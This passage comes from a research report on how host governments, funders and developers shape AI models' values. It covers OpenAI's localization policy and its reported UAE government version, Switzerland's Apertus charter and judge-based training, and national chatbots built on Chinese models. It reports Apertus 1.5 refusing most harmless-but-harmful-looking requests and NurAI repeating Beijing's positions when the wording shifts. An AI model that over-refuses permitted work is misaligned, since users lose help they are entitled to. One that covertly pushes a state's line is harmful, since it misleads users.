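| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | No | Partly, through duties to reduce risks |
| Russia's AI law | Applying for sovereign or national status | Yes, for requests and stored data | Yes, through a separate test, still in draft |
| US order on federal purchases | Selling a language model to a federal agency | No | Yes, for the models that agencies buy |
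| British copyright law | Copying works in Britain, or importing infringing copies | Yes, the place of training can decide a claim | Only indirectly, through the choice of training data |
| Saudi draft on data embassies | Hosting data in an approved hub | Yes, but foreign law would govern the data | No |

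## What host governments have obtained from AI companies

A government can also try to influence a model by bargaining with its developer. The United Arab Emirates hosts hardware for OpenAI and has invested in the company. According to one anonymous source, it hoped for a version of ChatGPT that would follow the monarchy's political line, but it isn't publicly known whether it got one. Estonia has a localized ChatGPT for students, apparently without hosting anything for OpenAI. In Memphis, which has one of the world's largest AI clusters, residents have fought over air pollution and water, but hardly at all over the model trained there.

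### What OpenAI will change for a country

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published its policy on localized versions, which are variants of a global model adapted to one country's language, law or norms. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that governments had told the company they wanted more than a translation and wanted to build AI with OpenAI. Since few countries can develop a leading model themselves, OpenAI proposed to adapt its own.

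The policy lets OpenAI change a model's language and tone for a country and leave out content that local law forbids. If OpenAI leaves something out, it has to tell the user in the answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing that information. OpenAI also promises to mark anything it adds. It says localization cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented" in ChatGPT and its other consumer products.

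If OpenAI made a version for Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime, it could discuss the monarchy in very formal Thai but could not quietly drop the criticisms that the global version mentions. If the law required OpenAI to remove them, a student in Bangkok would see a notice that something was missing and could look for it elsewhere. DeepSeek's R1 gave users no such notice when it replaced an answer about Taiwan with a stock passage.

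OpenAI has what it calls red lines, which apply to every use of its models, including by governments. For example, it prohibits using the models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to discourage them from taking part in civic life.

The policy may still leave a government some room to influence the model's values. It protects facts more clearly than values, and OpenAI also says that localized AI should reflect a country's "cultural norms and values". If a woman asks whether she should move in with her husband's parents, a localized version might encourage her more than the global version does, without getting any fact wrong. That would change the model's values as this report uses the word, and it is hard to tell from the policy whether OpenAI would allow it.

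The exception for legal requirements also lets a government have a subject removed by passing a law against it, whether or not the country has a data centre. The rule on balance would then no longer protect the content, so OpenAI's promise to disclose the omission would matter a great deal.

The largest gap is that the 2025 Model Spec encouraged but did not require businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer commitments. OpenAI reasoned that users could always turn to the consumer version for a transparent experience. Objectivity is also only a default in the Spec. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that explicit instructions can override it, though the company promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. A ministry that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models could therefore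 instruct the chatbot to defend government policy, as long as it stayed within the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies.

### After the October revision

These rules seem to have survived OpenAI's reorganisation of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz compared the two texts and found the red-line principles unchanged. In the 2025 version, the list of these principles included a promise that localization would not override the Spec's binding rules, so that promise should still stand.

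But the promise covers only rules that rank above the guidelines. If OpenAI made objectivity a guideline, a localized version could depart from it without breaking the promise. OpenAI can lower a rule's rank, as it did in the October revision when it moved the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level to one that users can override. The new Spec includes honesty and transparency as one of its five values, so the rule on objectivity probably continues in some form.

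Mowshowitz also noticed that the description of the highest level's purpose now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". If those include the laws of the user's country, governments may find it a little easier to get content removed. But Mowshowitz did not discuss localization, and the wording could equally refer to users who ask for help with a crime.

### The Emirates as host, investor and customer

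OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 have been partners since October 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. In May 2025 they announced Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw one gigawatt of power. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to its *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The Emirates also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites, and the partners worked out the deal in close coordination with the US government.

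The Emirati investment company MGX, which is backed by G42, also bought shares in OpenAI itself in October 2025, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In this secondary sale, the money went to existing shareholders rather than to the company, so it gave MGX less bargaining power than a new investment would have. But OpenAI has kept seeking new investment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise a further $50 billion in February 2026. In November, funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

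Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42, runs the UAE's largest sovereign wealth fund and serves as national security adviser to his brother, the president. When G42 asks OpenAI for something, even OpenAI would find it hard to tell whether the request came from a customer, an investor or a government.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's use. People familiar with the project said it would suit the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

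That last claim matters most here, but it comes from one unnamed person describing what one side hoped for while the details were still unsettled, so it does not show that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI could certainly have done what that side wanted. Albergotti reported that the company adapts a finished model for a country through further post-training, because training a new one would cost too much. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, changing the example answers at this stage was enough to shift a model's stance on immigration.

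OpenAI's own rules might have allowed it too. The promise not to alter the balance of facts covers consumer products, and this version was for a government. The red lines apply, but OpenAI did not write them with this case in mind. They would arguably rule out a chatbot that persuaded residents not to sign a petition, but probably not one that described the ruling family's achievements warmly to civil servants. OpenAI would have to decide, and outsiders might never learn its decision.

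The company planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, changing it only where Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti gave the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request broke the law. Albergotti also doubted that governments could control chatbots as well as they control social media, because a model's answers are hard to predict, users find ways around its restrictions, and anyone can download an open model without them.

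Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced the government version's release by early December 2026. Nobody outside the project has published a comparison of its answers with the global version's, so there is no evidence yet that the UAE has changed a model's values. Someone with access to both versions could compare them without much difficulty. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios for checking whether its models follow the Spec. An investigator could run these on each version and add questions about political parties, migrant workers and the ruling family.

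### The November agreements

The deals OpenAI did announce are more mundane. On 2 November 2026, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carried the state news agency WAM's account. The national oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models across its operations. Mubadala, a state investment fund, will use them to find and assess investments. A five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42 covers government, business and education.

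In the fourth project, the Abu Dhabi government has put some of its regulations into a form that software can read, so that a model can help officials check permit applications. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a pilot is already running on food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) says a senior official dated the partnership with the government to early 2026, so it began around the time of Albergotti's report.

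The permit project and ADNOC's project both run on machines inside the UAE. This goes further than the local storage that OpenAI sold to business customers in 2025, but it gives no more reason to expect different answers. The permit system applies Abu Dhabi's rules only because the government supplied them as text for the model to work with. A food agency in Denmark could do the same with a model running in Ireland.

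WAM's account mentions no localized model and no part for residents. The government version may have become part of the larger agreements, or the partners may have dropped it. The education agreement is worth watching because a version designed for officials would matter much more if schools started to use it.

Only officials and companies seem to have taken part in these deals. The UAE has no political parties, and its half-elected federal assembly is advisory. Roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who cannot vote. An Indian electrician who has lived in Abu Dhabi for twenty years is part of the host population, but he had no way to influence the deals, and neither did most Emirati citizens.

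### Hosting, money or custom

If the government version exists and follows the monarchy's line, it is hard to tell whether the data centre brought it about, because OpenAI for Countries combines the possible causes in one offer. A country that accepts the whole package becomes a host, an investor and a customer at once. When OpenAI launched the programme in May 2025, it aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

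The data centre may have been the least important of the three. The partnership with G42 began about a year and a half before the companies announced the campus. The UAE had already shown that it wanted AI suited to its own culture by releasing the first Jais model in 2023. It is still developing the series, and *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported the launch of Jais 3 in October 2026. Inception42 helped to build Jais 3 and will also sell OpenAI's models, so Abu Dhabi has an alternative if OpenAI refuses a request, at least for tasks that don't need the most capable models. This strengthens its position as a customer, and would do so even without a data centre.

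The usual argument for a host's bargaining power, that the company cannot move its site, also fits this case poorly. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, so much of the money tied up in it is Emirati, and the campus would lose much of its value if OpenAI left. The chips are also American and need export approval from Washington. But OpenAI needs more computing power than it can easily get at home, and few governments can offer a gigawatt. That must give Abu Dhabi some leverage, though there is no sign so far that it has used this to ask for changes in how the models answer.

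In the United States, it is even harder to tell how much influence comes from hosting OpenAI's hardware, because the country hosts much of that hardware and is also the company's home. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This was a real concession, but it concerned who could use the model and when, and did not change the model's values. The government could probably have obtained it even if all of OpenAI's machines had been in Norway, because the company's managers, offices and largest contracts would still have been in the United States.

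### Estonia's students

Estonia is the best evidence that a country can get a localized version without hosting. In the February policy, OpenAI described a pilot of ChatGPT for Estonian students that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, the edition OpenAI sells to schools and universities. Estonia had arranged for secondary school pupils to use ChatGPT Edu through a national programme, AI Leap, which began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils.

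OpenAI had announced no data centre in Estonia when the pilot started. It might rent some machines there without publicising it, but Estonia is small and has little spare electricity, so it would be an odd place for a large cluster. Estonia has also not been a major investor in OpenAI. It offered pupils, a government willing to move quickly and a good reputation in digital services, which made it a useful place for OpenAI to test the idea.

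Estonia asked for much less than the UAE reportedly did. A chatbot that covers the Estonian history syllabus is more useful to Estonian pupils, even if it answers questions about immigration the same way it does elsewhere. A change in teaching method can affect how a model behaves, for instance if it gives hints when a pupil wants the answer, but it is debatable whether that counts as a change of values. OpenAI has not published a comparison of how the Estonian version and the ordinary ChatGPT answer questions on disputed subjects.

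ChatGPT Edu is also a subscription for organisations, so the stricter consumer commitments may not bind the people who administer it. This is unlikely to cause trouble in Estonia, where the press would soon report a biased school chatbot, but the same arrangement would be more worrying in a country without a free press.

AI Leap is a partnership between the state and private donors. Unlike residents of Abu Dhabi, voters can hold the education ministry responsible for its part, but they did not vote on the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI's description of the pilot does not mention consulting pupils, parents or teachers. The company invited other interested countries to respond through their representatives in the United States, so it mainly expected to hear from officials. It consults the public on the Model Spec separately.

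### What people near the data centres ask for

Residents have had more influence over data centers than over the models trained in them. Memphis, Tennessee, is an unusually good place to look for influence over a model, because xAI both develops Grok and runs Colossus, the computing cluster there where it has trained Grok. Colossus opened in 2024 in a disused factory. City council members complained that they had learned of the project at the same time as the public.

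xAI powered the site partly with gas turbines, and ran them before it had an air permit. The people living nearby, most of them Black, already had an oil refinery and other heavy industry for neighbours. They spoke at a crowded public hearing, and the civil rights organisation NAACP threatened to sue. On 2 July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. The company had also promised a plant to recycle waste water for cooling, which would take pressure off the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. The city decided to spend a quarter of the property tax it receives from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles.

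Six days after the county issued the permit, Grok posted messages on X, Musk's social network, praising Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions, reversed the change and apologised. People in Memphis could complain like anyone else, but nothing they had won gave them a right to be consulted about Grok's instructions.

Abilene, Texas, the site of OpenAI's first Stargate campus, bargained over tax and jobs. The city agreed to forgo 85% of the project's property tax to attract the investment. It dealt mainly with the companies developing the site, which had no say over ChatGPT's behaviour, so a promise about the model would also have needed OpenAI's agreement.

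Norway got something closer to a national benefit. When OpenAI and its partners announced a hydroelectric-powered data centre near Narvik in July 2025, they promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to its computing capacity and offered its waste heat to local businesses. A research group in Tromsø might use that capacity to train a model with Norwegian values, but this would make the group a developer and would not change ChatGPT.

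The Malaysian state of Johor has become one of the largest data centre locations in Southeast Asia. In 2024 its government set up a committee to vet applications, which turned down nearly a third of them in its first months. The government later stopped approving the kinds of data centre that use the most water. Johor used its power over electricity and water to refuse companies that badly wanted to build.

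None of the publicly reported terms in these four places concerns how a model behaves. Some of the contracts are confidential, so such a clause could exist unreported, although a politician who had won one would have had good reason to mention it. The lack of such terms is not very surprising, since a health department can refuse a permit over nitrogen oxides but has no authority over the opinions a chatbot expresses, and an American court would probably reject a permit condition about them as a violation of free speech. Residents may also see no reason to ask for such terms. The people who objected to the data centre in Queensland would have had to live with its noise and water use regardless of how Claude answered questions about abortion.

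### Comparing the cases

| Place | Large AI cluster? | Localized version? | What the place obtained or was promised | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, under construction from 2025 | Reported in preparation for the government, no release announced | Local inference and AI services for the state | Officials, the ruling family and companies |
| Estonia | No OpenAI site announced when the pilot began | Yes, for students | Local curriculum and teaching methods | The state and private donors |
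| United States (federal) | Yes | No separate version | A staged release of GPT-5.6 | Officials |
| Memphis | Yes | No | Emission limits, a water recycling plant and money for nearby areas | Residents, campaigners and officials |
| Abilene | Yes | No | Investment and jobs, in exchange for a tax reduction | Mainly local officials and companies |
| Narvik | Planned in 2025 | None announced | Priority access for Norwegians and waste heat | Companies and officials |
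| Johor | Yes | None announced | Control over power and water use | State officials |

Estonia's case suggests that a country can get a localized version without having a data centre, and the cases of Narvik and Johor suggest that having one is not enough. Memphis and Abilene are weaker evidence that a data centre is not enough, because their residents speak English and live in the developers' own country. The ordinary version of Grok or ChatGPT already suits them fairly well, so they have less reason than Norwegians to ask for another.

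Residents were visibly involved only in Memphis, where the dispute was about pollution. When a government wanted the chatbot itself changed, officials held talks with the companies. It might still emerge that the UAE obtained a change in a model's values. If so, its investment and its business as a customer would be at least as likely to explain the change as its data centre.

A clearer test would compare two similar countries, only one of which hosts a cluster. If Norway and Denmark both asked OpenAI for a version that followed their public broadcasters' guidelines on political balance, and only Norway, the host, got it, hosting would look like a plausible reason, but neither country is known to have asked.

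## How Switzerland gave its own model a charter

Switzerland has its own model, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, the centre's public supercomputer in Lugano. The Swiss government funded the project, according to *Apertus* (2025), an announcement by USI, the university in Lugano. The developers also wrote a constitution for the model, the Swiss AI Charter, and trained the model on it. The host, developer and intended public overlap more in Switzerland than in Abu Dhabi or Memphis.

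*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the project's technical report, presents Apertus as a model for users all over the world. The model's pretraining text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English.

Hosting computing hardware helped Switzerland develop its own model. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and training the larger one took up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The training lasted three months, according to *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a set of slides by Schlag, one of the project's leaders. Few universities could afford to rent that much hardware, but the team could have trained on the same charter anywhere.

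### Sorting the questions

The charter played only a small part in the first stage of post-training, where 226 of the 4.2 million example answers the team used were about it. It mattered more in the rating stage that followed.

The team reasoned that people everywhere want much the same from an answer about algebra, but that what they want from an answer about immigration varies by country and culture. It therefore divided its questions into controversial and non-controversial ones. Most came from a public collection that the Allen Institute for AI had used for its own models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B labelled each one as controversial if a person's ideology would shape the answer, and as non-controversial if it had one correct answer regardless of ideology. The team then added controversial questions from two other collections. The final set had 380,537 non-controversial questions and 72,698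 controversial ones, which were about one in six of the total.

To check the sorting, volunteers at the two universities labelled 800 questions, and Qwen's labels matched theirs 73% of the time. Any two volunteers gave the same label in only 66% of cases, so Qwen may not have been much worse than a person. Its mistakes still matter, because the team used the charter to rate answers only to questions Qwen had labelled controversial. If Qwen labelled a question about nuclear power as purely technical, a different program rated the answers for general quality.

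### What the charter asks for

The charter has 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. Many would suit a chatbot from any country. Under Article 1, responses should be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a phrase already common in American AI research. Under other articles, the model should use verified facts, refuse harmful requests, leave medical and legal advice to professionals and admit that it is an AI.

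The Swiss political tradition is easiest to recognise in Articles 3 and 7. Under Article 3, the model should not take sides too soon, and should distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking "contested partisan positions". Under Article 7, it should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions to central ones, and "steady, careful steps" to radical change. Preferring careful steps is a political value, and a revolutionary or a radical libertarian would have good reason to object to it. It might, for example, give a voter who asked about abolishing the Swiss army a more cautious answer.

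### From a score to a training signal

Apertus generated ten answers to each controversial question. Two Llama and three Qwen models generated more. The team prompted these models to answer as various characters, including one based on the charter, so that the answers would differ.

Qwen3-32B then rated each answer from 1 to 9. It received the full charter, the question and one answer, with an instruction to give only the number. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so 50% on 6 and 50% on 7 produced a score of 6.5. The team also had the judge compare the five best answers to each question in pairs, because this had worked slightly better in tests.

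A score of 6.5 means little by itself, since some questions are easier to answer well than others. The training method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, therefore turns each score into a rank among Apertus's own answers:

q(y) = (number of Apertus's answers that score no higher than y) / n

where y is the answer in question and n is the number of answers Apertus wrote, here ten. Suppose someone asks whether Switzerland should join the European Union, and Apertus's ten answers score 4.1, 4.8, 5.0, 5.5, 5.9, 6.2, 6.4, 6.6, 7.0 and 7.3. A Llama answer that scores 6.5 does at least as well as seven of them, so its quantile reward is 0.7. A Qwen answer that scores 7.5 gets 1.0.

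Training then makes high-ranking answers more likely than before this stage, and low-ranking answers less likely. With the settings Hernández-Cano and colleagues report, the dividing line for an answer of average length works out to a rank of about 0.9. Apertus would become more likely to write something like the Qwen answer and less likely to write something like the Llama answer, even though the Llama answer was better than most of Apertus's own answers.

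Only the order of the scores counts, so the result would be the same if the judge gave every answer an extra point. But if it ranked answers higher for favouring joining the EU, Apertus would learn that preference.

### What 163 residents agreed to

Before training, the team asked whether Swiss residents accepted the charter. It recruited 163 of them through a laboratory at ETH Zurich and Prolific, a website that pays research participants. About 88% passed an attention check, leaving roughly 143. Each read all 11 articles in random order and rated how far chatbots should follow them, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

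Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3% among the residents, leaving out those who were neutral or unsure. The figures they give for the 11 articles actually average 96.4%, and the lowest is 92.6%, for the article on the limits of professional advice. If the neutral answers count, 90.8% of all answers were positive. The researchers concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

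The survey supports only the weaker conclusion that few of these residents objected to the charter. It does not show that the values are particularly Swiss, because the team did not ask anyone in another country. Germans and Texans would probably also want a chatbot to use verified facts. Unlike the Americans in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, the residents did not choose the subjects or write the principles.

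The wording also made agreement easy. Each article combines several demands, so a person who liked the neutral presentation of facts in Article 7 but disliked its preference for gradual change could give only one answer for both. People can also support principles that conflict in practice. Nearly everyone wanted the chatbot to prevent harm and to respect people's autonomy, but the survey did not ask what it should tell an adult who wants to fast for two weeks, a case where those principles conflict.

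In a second task, the residents ranked the articles by importance. They put the article on facts and sound reasoning far ahead of the rest, and also ranked human control and preventing harm highly. Collective decision-making, the most recognisably Swiss article, was among the lowest, along with long-term sustainability and resolving value conflicts. The residents seem to have cared most about the parts of the charter that people elsewhere would also want.

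The team does not mention changing the text in response to the survey, so residents probably had little influence on it. The researchers, who work for public institutions, decided what the charter would say. The government paid for the project, but neither it nor the researchers have described any role for ministers or parliament in drafting the charter. There was no vote on the charter, although Switzerland holds several national votes a year.

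### A Chinese judge and American answers

In USI's announcement, Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, said that the team wanted answers in line with "the principles of Swiss democracy" and that the responses "are checked to assess which are appropriate and which are not". Schlag states that the team trained Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback", and for the charter, Alibaba's model did the checking.

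Schlag also complains in the slides that existing models follow foreign interests, and warns that "whoever controls the development controls how the AI behaves". The Swiss team controlled the development. It wrote the charter, chose the judge and could have rejected the results. Alibaba's only part in the project was publishing open weights. But the charter leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation, and values from Alibaba could have entered there.

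Under the charter, Apertus should not take sides too soon, but on a question about Taiwan, for example, the judge has to decide what counts as a side. In CEIAS's test, a Qwen model nearly always fell back on official Chinese positions on the subject. If the judge, Qwen3-32B, treated Beijing's claim as a plain fact, it might score an answer repeating that claim highly for accuracy. This could affect Apertus only if the training questions covered Taiwan and a candidate answer made the claim. Nobody has published a test of whether this happened.

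The team tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then checking whether the judge's scores fell accordingly. This shows that the judge recognises a bad answer, but not that it would agree with a Swiss reader on which of two good answers is more neutral.

The sample answers could have influenced Apertus more than the judge did, because Apertus learned directly from their wording. A Llama answer that beat all ten of Apertus's own could pass on its tone, caution or assumptions about what counts as moderate. OpenAI's models probably influenced Apertus too, since about 7% of the example answers in the first stage came from WildChat, the OpenAI conversations that Bhatia and colleagues also used. A neutral answer about immigration could therefore reflect Swiss neutrality or a habit learned from OpenAI's models.

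A reward model, which predicts people's ratings, scored the answers to the non-controversial questions. Other developers had built it on Llama 3.1 using 26 million pairs of answers. It probably influenced style and thoroughness more than politics, except where controversial questions had been misclassified as non-controversial.

Some foreign influences could not reach Apertus by these routes. The Swiss team pretrained it from scratch, whereas many national models start from Meta's or Alibaba's weights. A filter on Alibaba's own service could not have affected the judging, because the team ran Alibaba's model itself. The sample answers could not pass on a refusal they did not contain, although the judge could still have favoured refusals that Apertus wrote.

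### What version 1.5 changed

On 24 July 2026, ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5, which can also understand images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new way of training the model on the charter. Apertus answers a question, and a newer Qwen model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on improving the answer. The software then calculates how likely Apertus would have been to write each word of its answer had it seen the advice, and trains it to match those likelihoods without the advice.

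The team had tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers, which would have removed the foreign judge from this stage. Apertus followed the charter better that way, winning 73.2% of comparisons, compared with 67.4% with Qwen's advice. But its mathematics scores fell by roughly 3%, and the team chose Qwen. This suggests that Switzerland could do without a Chinese judge if it accepted a modest drop in mathematics scores.

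Only the smaller model went through the charter stage. In an early trial, the stage had made the larger model worse at mathematics, so the team released that model without it. The team later traced the problem to an error in the software settings, and found that the corrected stage would have raised the larger model's charter score by only 2.4%.

| Part of post-training | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
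|---|---|---|
| Sample answers that training ranked | Apertus, Llama and Qwen | Apertus itself, plus 24 models for the larger version |
| Judge of general quality | A reward model built on Llama | Two Qwen models |
| Judge of adherence to the charter | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B, for the smaller version only |
| Questions used with the charter | 72,698 controversial ones | 8,354 about safety |
| Author of the charter | The Swiss team | The same |

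Most of the smaller model's gain in charter score came before the charter was introduced, in a stage where Qwen models rated answers for general qualities such as helpfulness. That stage raised the score from 34.3 to 56.8, and the charter stage then raised it to 66.7. The larger model rose from 50.9 to 72.2 without any charter stage. Much of what the charter score measures therefore seems to be general answer quality, which fits the breadth of the charter's articles.

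Public AI, the organisation that runs Apertus for international users, says in its announcement *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that version 1.5 "strengthens adherence" to the charter. The scores above compare only stages of version 1.5, so they do not show whether it follows the charter better than version 1.0. Public AI also offers logged-in users the larger model, which did not go through the charter stage.

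The largest measured change in the models' refusals was on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% before these later stages to 81.5% after them, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues point out that some of these requests arguably deserve a refusal. But most of the increase came while Qwen was rating general quality, and under Article 8 of the charter, the model should do nearly the opposite and avoid "paternalistic interventions". The team wants to reduce this caution in future versions.

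Unlike version 1.0, version 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it, especially in less widely spoken languages. The team searched its post-training data and found nothing that gave the model another identity. It suspects a less visible influence from machine-written text on the web or reasoning published by other developers. If so, a developer can publish all its data and still not know everything its model has learned from foreign models.

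### The revision that has not happened

Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to open the charter to "a democratized process" with other institutions and communities. That revision does not appear to have happened by early December 2026. In April, Schlag presented the charter as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". Public AI says the document is now called the Apertus Charter, but in October Xu and colleagues still described it as the one introduced with version 1.0.

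A public revision could still change the model, because the training method can use any text as its standard. If Swiss citizens voted to add an article on the status of the national languages, the team could train the model on it within days. Voting would also give citizens a clearer way to influence the model than the survey did.

### Are the answers Swiss?

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether Apertus's values are distinctively Swiss, though companies have tested its quality. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the Zurich agency Liip tried it in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, and found version 1.5 more useful than its predecessor but worse than commercial models at keeping to its sources. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, praised its translations between the national languages,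 and the canton has decided to use it for administrative documents. These strengths are good reasons for a Swiss office to choose Apertus, but they have little to do with the values it expresses when answering a question about, for example, immigration.

The developers' test, SwitzerlandQA, measures knowledge of Switzerland. The larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 69.8%, below two models from Californian companies: Meta's Llama 3.3, with 74.2%, and Google's Gemma 4, a smaller model, with 77.8%. A model with a lower score could still reflect Swiss values better, but measuring that would need a separate test.

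Such a test would have to remove the system prompt. LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, provides one for Apertus 1.5 with instructions to "emphasize consensus-building and federalist principles", follow Swiss constitutional values, and write German without the letter ß, as the Swiss do. Some of what looks Swiss may therefore come from a page of instructions that any user can delete or paste into Llama.

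The Apertus team has published versions of the smaller model from just before and just after the charter stage. A researcher could start by putting Barmettler's questions about Swiss politics to both, since that study included no Swiss model. Any consistent difference in the answers would be the effect of the charter as Qwen interpreted it. The stage took two hours on 128 chips, so a well-equipped university could also repeat it with a different judge or another country's charter and see whether the answers changed.

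## National models built on foreign ones

Unlike Apertus, many national models are made by further training an existing model, called a base model, from another developer. Sherkala's makers, for example, started with Meta's Llama. The national team decides what the further training contains, but the base model already has values from its original developer. In the cases researchers have tested, local training seems to change a model's answers on the subjects it covers but not on many others.

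### Russian chatbots with Chinese weights

The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five leading Russian chatbots and concluded that four of them are built on Alibaba's Qwen, as bne IntelliNews reported in July 2026. The four come from Yandex, T-Bank, the mobile operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries. The exception was Sberbank's GigaChat, whose developers have acknowledged that DeepSeek V3 inspired it. If they borrowed DeepSeek's technical design but not its weights, they did not import the opinions expressed in DeepSeek's answers.

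Yandex explains in its documentation that it used Qwen because a full training cycle starting from Qwen's weights takes roughly a tenth as long as one starting from random weights. This matters in Russia, where data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as xAI's campus near Memphis. A shortage of data centres may therefore affect a model's values indirectly, because a country with too little computing power to pretrain a large model has to start from another country's.

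Novaya Gazeta Europe identified the base models but did not measure the chatbots' values. The values Russian users encounter probably depend on whether the developer started from a pretrained or a post-trained version of Qwen, since Alibaba publishes some models in both forms. Yandex has used the pretrained version of Qwen 2.5, and Bladon and Bent found that a small Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference for China at that stage. T-Bank started from Qwen3-32B, the post-trained model that the Swiss team used as a judge. Newer pretrained versions may be less neutral. Conmy reported in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* that a pretrained Qwen 3.5 model already showed a good deal of Chinese censorship.

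The Kremlin might not mind some of what Alibaba's post-training adds to Qwen. When CEIAS asked the model in English about various countries' policies on Taiwan, 86% of its answers gave China's official position instead of the country's own policy. Russia's government also regards Taiwan as part of China.

### Chinese official positions in adapted models

In 2026 the China Media Project, an American nonprofit, published tests of models from ten companies. Some were Chinese developers, and others were foreign companies that had built on Chinese models. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues concluded that none of the ten was completely free of "information guidance", the Communist Party's practice of shaping what people believe by choosing what to tell them and what to withhold. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, paid for the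 work.

The researchers asked questions in several languages about subjects including Xinjiang, Taiwan, religious freedom and China's international reputation. They began a new conversation for each question and asked it three times if they doubted the first answer. They ran most of the models outside the developers' own services, so the services' filters could not affect the results. They looked for two kinds of propaganda. "Hard" propaganda is a short, firm statement of the official position, full of slogans. "Soft" propaganda looks like an ordinary chatbot answer but plays down criticism of China or presents it as bias.

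The study was qualitative, so it shows what the models can produce, not how often they produce it. Its conclusion about all ten companies also relies on a low threshold for failure, because a few guided answers were enough. Soft propaganda is especially hard to judge, since a chatbot might also list mostly achievements when asked about Canada's reputation. An earlier China Media Project investigation, summarised by CEIAS, partly resolves this doubt. It found that Qwen3's internal instructions were to keep answers about China positive, but to be "neutral and objective" about the United States, Kenya and Belgium.

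The most instructive case of adaptation is NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. Zetrix AI, a Malaysian company that runs the country's online government services, built it on DeepSeek V3 with technical help from DeepSeek and launched it in August 2025. NurAI draws on the work of Islamic scholars from across Southeast Asia and adjusts its answers to the user's location. Zetrix presents it as an alternative to Western and Chinese models, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised it at the launch.

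On some subjects the adaptation clearly worked. When the researchers asked NurAI in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's positions on LGBT rights, it emphasised the suffering of LGBT people. When they asked in Malay or Indonesian, it advised LGBT people to change their ways and "turn towards Allah", which DeepSeek's staff are unlikely to have trained it to do.

NurAI seems to have kept much of DeepSeek's outlook on China. It gave a balanced answer when the researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When they typed "it's own country" instead, it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Perhaps Zetrix's training changed the usual response and left the older one in the weights, where slightly unfamiliar wording could still trigger it. However, chatbots' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and without counts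 of how often each answer appeared, nobody can say how much the apostrophe mattered.

Asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, NurAI replied that doing so was contrary to an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle. Asked whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, it cautioned against labelling people hastily. A Muslim reader might find these answers more persuasive than DeepSeek's stock passages, because they present Beijing's position as religious principle.

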